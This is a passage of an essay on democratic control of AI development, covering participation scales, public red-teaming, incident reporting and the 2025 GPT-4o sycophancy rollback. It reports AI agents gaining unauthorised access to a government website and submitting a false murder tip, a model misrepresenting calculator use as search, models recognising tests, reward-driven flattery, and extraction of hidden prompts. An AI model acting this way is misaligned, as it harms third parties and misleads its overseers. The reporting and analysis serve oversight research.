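Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels as a scale for such claims. They based it partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. The example in the table is a hypothetical rule about when a chatbot may write a pupil's essay.

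| Level | Where the power lies | The essay rule |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Staff write the rule |
| L1 | A public process informs the company, which chooses when to ask and what | An assembly makes recommendations and staff interpret them |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand | The assembly drafts the rule; the company can reject it only by that method |
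| L3 | The decision binds the company if it is feasible and within the remit | The assembly's rule takes effect |
| L4 | A condition agreed beforehand starts a binding process automatically | An assembly meets whenever a new model is ready for deployment |
| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | They can change the trigger, the remit and the procedure |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from L0 to L1. The public informed Anthropic, which decided what to do with the answers. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its method for merging, rewording and rejecting rules before it saw any, and a binding promise to adopt the result could have brought it to L3. Neither change would have required more participants or better software. By the same standard, OpenAI's 2025 exercise was at L1.

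The scale measures how much power a company gives up. Separate criteria cover whether the process is good enough to be given that power, for instance whether participants are representative and well informed. Binding a company to a badly made decision could be worse than letting the company ignore it. A process can also have a lot of power over a very small matter. The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook, has L4 power over individual posts but can only advise on the policies behind them, which is L1.

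The public's control over framing therefore does not increase steadily with each level. Even at L3, the company can choose the question, so it could honestly advertise a binding public vote that covered only a chatbot's tone and left out the other four decisions about a release. The company loses control over when to ask at L4, and also over what to ask at L5.

Ovadya and colleagues would move only some decisions up the scale. They see a stronger case for sharing a decision when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and major changes to models people have come to depend on. Safety thresholds meet all three conditions, since a model that helps attackers break into a hospital's computers endangers patients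 who have never used it. Yet none of the exercises described above dealt with these thresholds.

A company might run an excellent process and still lack the authority to run it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which concerns what gave someone the right to set those goals. Abiri thinks fair procedures can make a company's rules less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should make rules for everyone. A thousand Americans recruited by a company are not a political community and have no mandate from one. Abiri wants consequential rules to come from institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them, and he wants ordinary people to be able to follow the reasons for those rules and have a real chance to challenge them.

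Ovadya and colleagues agree that governments are indispensable but don't think everyone should wait for them. Their reasons are that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are less democratic than a good assembly would be. The disagreement matters less for default behaviour, where a company may have to correct a fault within days and advice is much better than nothing. It matters a great deal for decisions about building and releasing models, because these put people at risk who have no relationship with the company. Abiri has the better case on those decisions, because even a binding promise from one developer would leave its competitors free to carry on.

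### Publics that outlast the consultation

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to the whole approach of inviting people to deliberate. Research on AI and democracy, some of it paid for by AI companies, concentrates on bringing together randomly selected citizens to reason about a problem. Farrell and Han think this leaves out most of politics. People usually form their views as members of groups with interests, such as unions, churches and parties, and these groups bargain over many years. A group that loses keeps taking part because it might win later. An assembly that meets for a few weekends can produce sensible recommendations, but it then disbands and can't respond if anyone ignores them.

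One of their examples is an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. David Robinson tells its history in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The weight it gave to a patient's age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. Reaching a compromise took a decade. Not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it.

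They also point to ISAIAH, a Minnesota organisation that brings together Islamic centres, churches, rural groups, students and 500 childcare centres. It belonged to a coalition that won a large expansion of the state's welfare programmes in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate. The coalition's members had different interests and kept negotiating over them, and the coalition survived attempts to split it.

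Unlike a randomly chosen assembly, which answers the question it is given, a lasting organisation can influence the framing by raising questions uninvited. The thousand people who ranked OpenAI's sample answers in 2025 had no way to reconvene in October 2026 and ask what had become of their views. A translators' union could do that, and it could also ask why a company was building a translation system at all, then go to a legislature if it got no answer.

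Lasting organisations also have faults. A decade is a long time when new models appear every few months. Developers are among the best-organised interests in AI, and a freelance translator who belongs to no union would have a better chance of being heard in a random sample. Farrell and Han accept that deliberation can supplement organised politics, and admit that they sharpened the contrast for the sake of argument. Unions, parents' groups and patients' groups could reasonably put questions on the agenda, and a random assembly could weigh the answers. So far, developers have convened something like these assemblies but set the agenda themselves.

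### Framing questions about an unseen product

Developers can reply that nobody outside the companies could have framed these decisions well. Before ChatGPT, very few people had used a capable chatbot, and most people could not have said what it should be for or how it should answer a pupil who wanted an essay. A citizens' assembly on AI in 2021 might have spent its time on robots and driverless cars.

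This is partly right. People need to know a technology to list the options well, but they need to know much less about it to say which problems are worth solving or what harm would be reason enough to stop. A patient who could never design a drug can say which symptom troubles her most and which side effects she would not accept. The families in the kidney debate could not have written the algorithm, but they could argue about whether it should favour the young. They already knew what a transplant was, though, which gave them an advantage over someone asked about a new kind of AI.

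Developers themselves also frame the questions about products the public has not yet seen. OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities set thresholds for models that do not exist yet. The company's experts know more than the public about what such a model might do, but a legislature or an assembly can question experts, as a jury does, and then decide how much risk is acceptable.

The reply also becomes weaker with each release. By December 2026 people had lived with chatbots for four years. If the releases have taught them something about what they want from the next model, developers can ask them before building it. If people still know too little to be asked, the releases have not given them the understanding that OpenAI's claim about collective steering depends on.

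Every new model will have something about it that nobody outside the company has tried. But employees use a model before its release, so a few hundred randomly chosen citizens could too, unless it was too dangerous to show them. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI gave people concrete answers to compare instead of a long document to read, and they had no difficulty forming preferences. The same approach could work for the larger question of whether to release a model, if participants saw what it could do, heard from people whose work it might change, and then discussed the decision.

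### Where to put the question of pace

How fast to develop AI is a decision on which the American public has a clear view. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast. Many of them presumably use AI, but they can still consistently want it to develop more slowly, just as a driver can keep up with traffic and want a lower speed limit.

The poll does not show what people want to slow down. Some may want developers to slow progress by training less capable models. Others may want longer gaps between releases, or may only want their employer to stop replacing software every few months. A single question framed by the pollsters cannot distinguish between these views. People would have to choose between specific proposals before anyone could act on their answer.

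At present they have few places to do so. Feedback on the Model Spec concerns behaviour, so a suggestion that OpenAI wait two years before its next model would not fit under any of the Spec's headings. Customers can cancel a subscription, but the developer may go on training with money from other sources. Altman wrote in April 2026 that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That would involve public authorities, but he did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

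Landemore proposes consulting people around the world about what they want AI to do and never do. AI systems would run the first round and produce a draft within months, broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible. People would then correct the draft through online deliberation, and local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify or replace it. She appeals to the heads of the AI companies to pay for this because no government is moving fast enough. Her plan could turn a vague majority view into definite proposals about pace. But companies would be using their own models to run a consultation about their own speed, and Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that such models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. An independent body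 would have to control the questions and the summary, and someone with authority over the companies would have to enforce the result.

Legislatures have that authority. Voters can raise the question of pace with them, though only as one issue among many, and a single state cannot set the pace for the world. Some people fear that involving the public would slow AI down and let undemocratic countries get ahead. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes need not be slow. That is a fair answer for most decisions, but the majority in the poll wants slower development, so here slowing down would be the purpose of the decision and not a side effect of the procedure. People who object to that are objecting to the public's answer. They may be right, and a government that feared a foreign rival might overrule the majority for good reasons, but it would have to face the voters afterwards,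 unlike the developers who now set the pace.

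## Who sees the results

Anyone who wants to set the pace of AI or judge a release needs to know what earlier releases did. Dewey was content to let experts discover such facts as long as they published them. With AI, most of the experts and evidence are inside the companies, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, what leaks to the public, and what they can find by testing the models.

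### What the developer sees

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can log every conversation. It also receives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, along with reports of abuse and bad answers. By testing two versions against each other, it learns which one users rate higher or come back to more often.

Logs are valuable because they contain failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use reasoning models to find these failures from users' replies. A user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" has reported a fault without using a feedback button.

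OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts the answers that break the rules, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After release, OpenAI can check it by running the same count on real conversations with the new model.

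The company tried this on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) also examines kinds of misbehaviour that became much more or less common after a release. In the 13 cases where the methods could be compared, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

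Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. An outsider who has to invent test prompts may therefore learn how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the worst failures. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

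OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that error. Nobody else could have discovered it, because the true rate comes from ChatGPT conversations that only the company can read. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers put their forecasts and the later results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Outsiders could then see whether the forecasts were improving, although they would still have to trust the company's count.

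Even the company had only a partial view. It excluded users who had not allowed it to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, its coding tool and software that calls its models directly. Much of what people do with AI at work falls into these categories.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

Outsiders can see what people say about a model in public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seem to have grown substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened. But researchers would need usage data, not just the posts, to tell how many people used ChatGPT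 in this way and whether the new model was the reason.

They can also repeat OpenAI's experiment on public data. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from users who agreed to the release of their de-identified chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran about 100,000 of these conversations through five recent OpenAI models in a companion study for OpenAI, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Although the chats were two to three years old, the forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the real rate. The average error was 2.44 times with WildChat, compared with 1.75 times with OpenAI's own recent data.

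This helps outside researchers and lets them compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four developers on the same 10,000 prompts, which no developer could do with private logs because it can't see its rivals'. They used an OpenAI model as the judge and admitted that it might score OpenAI's models too highly, although the ranking hardly changed when they tried a second OpenAI judge.

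The public data produced errors about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools over many steps, as for other behaviour. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and many of its users had only one or two exchanges with the chatbot. Outsiders therefore have a reasonable substitute for the developer's data on ordinary conversation but a very poor one for agents, which can do more damage without a person watching. They know how good the substitute is only because OpenAI compared it with private data. If people start using chatbots differently, outsiders won't be able to tell how well WildChat still matches actual use unless a developer repeats the comparison.

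Sheahan and Carroll want developers to support newer public collections of conversations, shared with users' consent, and check them against private data. That would be an improvement, though people who agree to share their conversations probably discuss different things from people who don't.

### What public red-teaming reveals

Some companies and civic groups have invited the public to red-team AI models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large annual security conference, tried to make models from leading developers misbehave. The White House had announced the developers' participation that May. Later events included a test of how five models answered questions about elections, and a gathering in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where participants also explored how AI might be useful to them.

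Researchers did fieldwork at DEF CON, studied other events in 2023 and 2024, and interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming. They found two ideas of what public feedback is for. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve its system. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight, because people use what they find to discuss whether and how anyone should use the technology, and to hold those in charge to account.

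The same discovery can serve as instrumental or deliberative feedback. Suppose a participant gets a chatbot to give a tenant false advice about eviction. As instrumental feedback, the exchange goes into a dataset that engineers use to make the next version more reliable. As deliberative feedback, it goes to a tenants' meeting, where people might ask why the housing office has replaced its advisers with a chatbot. The engineers could correct every such answer without addressing the tenants' question.

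Developers have mostly wanted instrumental feedback, which is clearly useful because a tenant would rather have correct advice than a good discussion of wrong advice. But participants learn little about what happens next. One industry practitioner thought rating and report buttons were probably a decent way to collect information, but pointed out that outsiders don't know how developers use it in retraining. A student who took part in a red-teaming competition worried that companies gained good publicity and valuable data from people who might not realise what they were giving away.

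Red-teaming can show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs or whom it hurts. In an afternoon, a hundred volunteers might produce a dangerous answer that ordinary users would see once in ten million conversations, or miss one that affects thousands of people every day. People who test models outside an organised event also take a legal risk. The researchers found that US law did not protect good-faith testing of generative AI, so a developer could suspend or sue someone who broke its terms of service to find a fault.

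### How separate complaints can reveal a pattern

Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it was a one-off error or part of a pattern. Aggregated individual reporting is a proposal for detecting such patterns. In the version Dai and colleagues set out in 2026, people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain findings lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

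The US has a database for reports of health problems after vaccination. When doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, they had only individual cases. Later analysis of reports to the database helped show that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. The American consumer finance regulator instead passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. The customer may get an answer, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints have not led to wider enforcement or new laws.

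The main difficulty is that some people complain more readily than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an administrator can allow for this without knowing exactly who complains and why. Suppose 100,000 pupils use an AI tutor, and 20% of them are still learning English. The administrator receives 1,000 reports of seriously misleading explanations, and 35% of the reports come from these pupils. The group's share of the reports is 35 / 20 = 1.75 times its share of the pupils.

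There are two possible reasons for this. The group may suffer the harm more often than average, or it may send in more reports for each case of harm. These two factors multiply, so

relative harm = over-representation in reports / relative tendency to report.

If the administrator can assume that these pupils report at most 1.25 times as readily as average, they are harmed at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If they report only half as readily, perhaps because the form is in English, they are harmed 1.75 / 0.5 = 3.5 times as often. But if they report 1.75 times as readily, they are harmed no more often than average. The reports alone can't show which assumption is right, so the administrator would have to investigate, for instance by asking a random sample of pupils whether they had met the problem and whether they had reported it.

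An administrator who checks dozens of groups after every new report will eventually find one that seems to suffer unusually often just by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use a statistical test designed for repeated checks, with a stricter standard as the number of groups grows.

This would produce evidence that no single pupil could have gathered and that a developer would find hard to dismiss as an anecdote. Volunteers have already done something similar with other technology. The FairFare project collected data on rideshare drivers' pay, and its statistics helped drivers to organise and led to legislation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm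 because of the study.

Who runs the system therefore matters a great deal. A developer would know exactly when it changed the model and could fix faults at once, but it could also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body could publish the findings and put pressure on the developer, but it would know much less about the model. Such projects also often close when their grants run out. Without any formal system, a problem may have to spread on social media before a company reacts, as happened with a GPT-4o update in 2025. Faults that are dull or affect only a small group are unlikely to attract that much attention.

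Dai, Raji and colleagues see reporting as a missing part of democratic AI, because consent to being governed has to continue after a government takes office, and people need a way to withdraw it. Reporting alone doesn't give them that, but it can help scattered people discover that they share a problem. Dewey thought a public had to do this before it could act.

This approach works best for users. The calculation above relied on knowing that 20% of the pupils were learning English. Nobody has a comparable figure for people who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it. A reporting system could still collect complaints from translators who have lost clients, but it would have no reliable total to compare them with.

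### How the public learned of two incidents

In 2026, some of the most serious known failures happened while AI developers were testing models or using them for research. No customers were there to complain, and outsiders had to rely on the developers to notice the failures and disclose them.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next. The government released these documents to parliament in November, after a senator asked for them.

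| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
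| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The delay had several causes. OpenAI seems not to have known about the incident for up to 54 days, and found it by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took another 29 days to tell the agency. The government was responsible for the last two weeks, and the messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

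According to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman that the delay and the manner of the notice were unacceptable. He said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual, and announced a taskforce to review it. Most of the detailed timeline reached the public two months later, through parliament. Voters had a senator who could demand documents from the government, but no equivalent way to get OpenAI's internal records.

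The second case involved Anthropic. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. Anthropic published its own account two days later.

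The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Those families are part of the affected public, and could not have known that an AI company was testing a model on the website. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website, which it did not name.

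Both companies eventually disclosed what they had found, even though it embarrassed them. This is evidence that internal reviews can uncover incidents nobody else has noticed. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how many incidents remain undiscovered or undisclosed, because the disclosures include only what the companies found and decided to report.

### New duties and new observers

American states have begun to require some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

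Deadlines like these would have made a difference in Australia if they had applied there. Counting from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the breach, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, but OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A company that rarely checks its logs could comply and still report long after an incident.

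California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach and the false tip probably wouldn't qualify. The reports go to a state emergency office, which can legally keep them out of public records and will publish only an anonymised summary each year. The public will therefore learn much less about the worst incidents than the state does.

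Developers have also started to let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

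Unlike readers of a system card, these assessors could check whether OpenAI's forecasts and failure rates were accurate, if OpenAI let them repeat its counts on a sample of real conversations. They might also notice that a company had recorded an incident but not yet told the people affected.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates the staff's independence, because bank examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank can't decide how much of its business they may inspect. An AI developer chose these assessors and agreed the terms with them. The developer's right to redact is easy to defend for security flaws or model weights, but "confidential information" could cover much more. Readers could better judge how the developer uses this right if each report marked every redaction and gave the reason, and if the assessors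 could say publicly when they thought a redaction had hidden an important finding.

### What developers could publish

Developers have good reasons not to make their logs public. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a message. An account of a security flaw can help attackers if it appears before the flaw is fixed, and a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can be useful to anyone who copies it. Full publication would expose many of the people whom democratic oversight is supposed to protect.

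Security researchers have long handled a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This practice supports OpenAI's contacting the Australian agency before the press, but it doesn't justify the delay in contacting the agency, since an owner can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The company may have needed some of the 29 days to establish what had happened, but it could have sent a first warning and added details later.

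For most of what developers hold, a less revealing form would still be useful to the public.

| Developer's evidence | Cost of publishing it in full | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Exposes users' private lives | Failure rates by type; chats from users who agree to share them |
| Forecasts of misbehaviour | Examples may reveal private or dangerous material | Each forecast and the rate measured after release |
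| Security incidents | Helps attackers before a repair | The date of each step, with details after the repair |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Other people can copy them | The number known and the time taken to fix them |
| Users' complaints | May identify people or repeat false accusations | Totals by type and group, with the number of users in each group |
| Comparison tests | Reveals product plans to competitors | What the company measured and what it decided |

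Published rates could mislead if each company counted failures in its own way. A developer that searched hard for failures would find more of them and might look worse than a careless rival. Sheahan and Carroll point out that developers define forbidden content differently, which is why they gave their judge no fixed list of faults when comparing companies. Common definitions and an outside check on the counting would remove much of the disadvantage of searching carefully.

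When a company publishes rates instead of conversations, it also decides what gets counted. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's study are failures of the model, such as fabricating facts or encouraging self-harm. A parent might worry more about a chatbot that patiently and politely does her son's homework whenever he asks. No grader would count that as misbehaviour, so the rates would not include it.

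### Effects outside the logs

Some of the most important results of a release don't appear in anyone's logs. A chatbot's records may show that a pupil asked for an essay on *Macbeth* and received a good one, but not whether he can still write one by himself. Only a teacher who set him an unaided essay would find that out. Similarly, the developer may see that a publisher translated a hundred manuals, but not what the translator who used to do them now earns or whether she has found other work.

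Developers can ask their users about such effects and work with researchers. But users are the wrong people to ask about harm to non-users, and the effects on a pupil may take years to appear. By then the pupil may have changed schools and chatbots several times. Most of the evidence has to come from exam results, employment records, surveys, and teachers' and translators' organisations.

Public bodies can't do this work alone either, because they often don't know who uses AI. Suppose marks for unaided writing fell by 6 points in schools where most pupils use a chatbot, and by 4 points in schools where few do. The 2-point difference is a first estimate of the chatbot's effect, though the two groups of schools may differ in other ways. To calculate it, an education ministry needs to know how much pupils use the chatbot, as well as the marks it already has. The developer lacks the marks but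 knows roughly how much people use the chatbot in each area. If the developer shared usage totals for each school district, the ministry could make the comparison without reading any conversations.

The comparison would also need places where few pupils use a chatbot, and these become harder to find as access spreads. Alabama reformed its child welfare system county by county, so for a time some counties remained unreformed. A developer that releases a model to everyone in the same week gets a lot of data quickly, but leaves researchers almost nowhere to observe what would have happened without the model.

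## Who can change course, and when it is too late

Evidence about a release helps people only if they can still act on it. The test of revision is therefore whether somebody can change or stop a policy before the harm is done or everyone has come to depend on it.

### Three conditions for a fait accompli

A decision is a fait accompli for a group of people when it meets three conditions:

1. It took effect before they could contest it, meaning object to it in front of someone with the power to change it.
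2. Undoing it costs them more than preventing it would have.
3. The choices left to them are ways of coping with it.

The first condition alone would cover too many cases. A bakery that starts closing on Mondays may surprise its customers, but they can easily buy bread on Sunday or go elsewhere. A dam can meet the second and third conditions without being a fait accompli if the people of the valley fought it at a public inquiry and lost. The third condition describes what Dewey called accommodation, in which people change their own habits because they can't change the thing they face.

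The burden in the second condition is the one on the people affected, which may be very different from the developer's. A developer can switch off a model in minutes, while a teacher who wanted it switched off might have to campaign for years to get a law passed. The same release can therefore be a fait accompli for the teacher but not for a subscriber who can cancel. The definition also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on the result being bad, so a council that builds a good playground while the neighbours are on holiday has still presented them with a fait accompli.

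### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other people have built their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission of the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A government could have reshaped motoring fairly easily then, but nobody could have warned it about smog or traffic jams, and cities depended on the car by the time these problems were obvious.

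Releasing AI in small steps is meant to let people learn from a real product while little depends on it, so that for a short time after each release they have both the knowledge and the ability to change course. This works if the important effects appear before the next release and if going back doesn't get harder with each release.

The second requirement is easy to overlook because small steps that are each easy to reverse when taken can be hard to reverse together. For example, a publisher might move a tenth of its translation work to a chatbot after each of seven releases. After the first, it could give the work back to its translators within a week. By the seventh, the translation department has closed without anybody having decided to close it, and two of the translators have retrained as nurses.

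Collingridge advised accepting that forecasts will be wrong and choosing options whose errors people can discover quickly and correct easily. Iterative deployment is much better at revealing errors quickly than at making them easy to correct. OpenAI wants people to build its models into their daily work, which makes the models useful but also hard to remove.

### What a withdrawal can undo

A release is easiest to undo when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's own computers. Someone who tries the model and dislikes it rarely faces a fait accompli, because she didn't have to start using it and can usually stop easily. For people who don't use the model but are affected by it, the question is whether anyone can make the developer withdraw it if the developer doesn't want to.

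Developers can't roll back a model whose weights the public has downloaded, as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after OpenAI withdrew a faulty update. A government could still forbid companies to sell services based on the model, and most people would eventually move to newer ones. But if a fraudster keeps a copy, the targets can only try to protect themselves, so anyone who objects to publishing the weights has to be heard beforehand. One advantage of downloads is that people can keep using a model they like after its developer has lost interest in it.

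A model can change habits and jobs permanently even if it is later withdrawn. Suppose a translator lost her clients to a chatbot, and the developer then withdrew it. Her former clients have already spent the money they saved on something else, and they would probably look for another chatbot before calling her. She may also have taken a different job. When one developer withdraws a model, its customers move to rivals, so only a rule that covers all developers could bring the work back. Even that rule would come too late for a pupil who has finished school without learning to write an essay.

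### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case of a developer changing course is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release.

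OpenAI had made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. With this update, it wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It had several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and combined them because each looked beneficial by itself.

To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt and scores them with a set of reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This time OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

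Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. A user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, then

frank answer = 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering answer = 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

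Training rewards the frank answer when *w* is below one third and flattery when it is above. In a real model many signals interact, and OpenAI has not published how it weights them, but the same kind of tipping point can arise when a company adds a popular signal to one that used to dominate.

OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about the change in its tone. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

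| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first, short explanation |
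| Friday 2 May | Published the full account |

Users complained sooner than any formal report could have appeared, posting conversations in which ChatGPT praised terrible ideas. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and that AI experts and former executives had joined the complaints. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT celebrated hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI restored the old version for free users first and for paying users later the same day.

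OpenAI alone chose the experiment's aim, the new signal and the measures of success. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users found out they were in an experiment when their chatbot began calling them geniuses. OpenAI could observe the results in its usage data, while the public had screenshots and had to guess at the cause. Fortune (2025) describes how a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the change, and compared them to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI made the decision to revise the model itself, though under heavy pressure.

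OpenAI's response was impressive as revision, which Dewey wanted to be ready and flexible. The company restored the old version within five days of starting to release the new one. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce small changes along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first explanation thin, was delighted with the second and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

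The case also supports OpenAI's claim that it learns from deployment, because the release exposed in one weekend a fault that the evaluations had missed. But testers had noticed something before the release, so OpenAI might have caught the fault by taking them more seriously. Outsiders could also judge the model against OpenAI's own Model Spec, which has a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune.

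Users' thumbs-up ratings probably helped to make the chatbot flatter people, and their complaints helped to end the flattery. A rating shows that someone liked a particular answer, perhaps because it was flattering, while a complaint that the chatbot flatters everyone is a judgement about how it ought to treat people. Someone can enjoy a compliment and still think the chatbot shouldn't flatter everyone, so a developer that learns mainly from ratings may never hear that objection.

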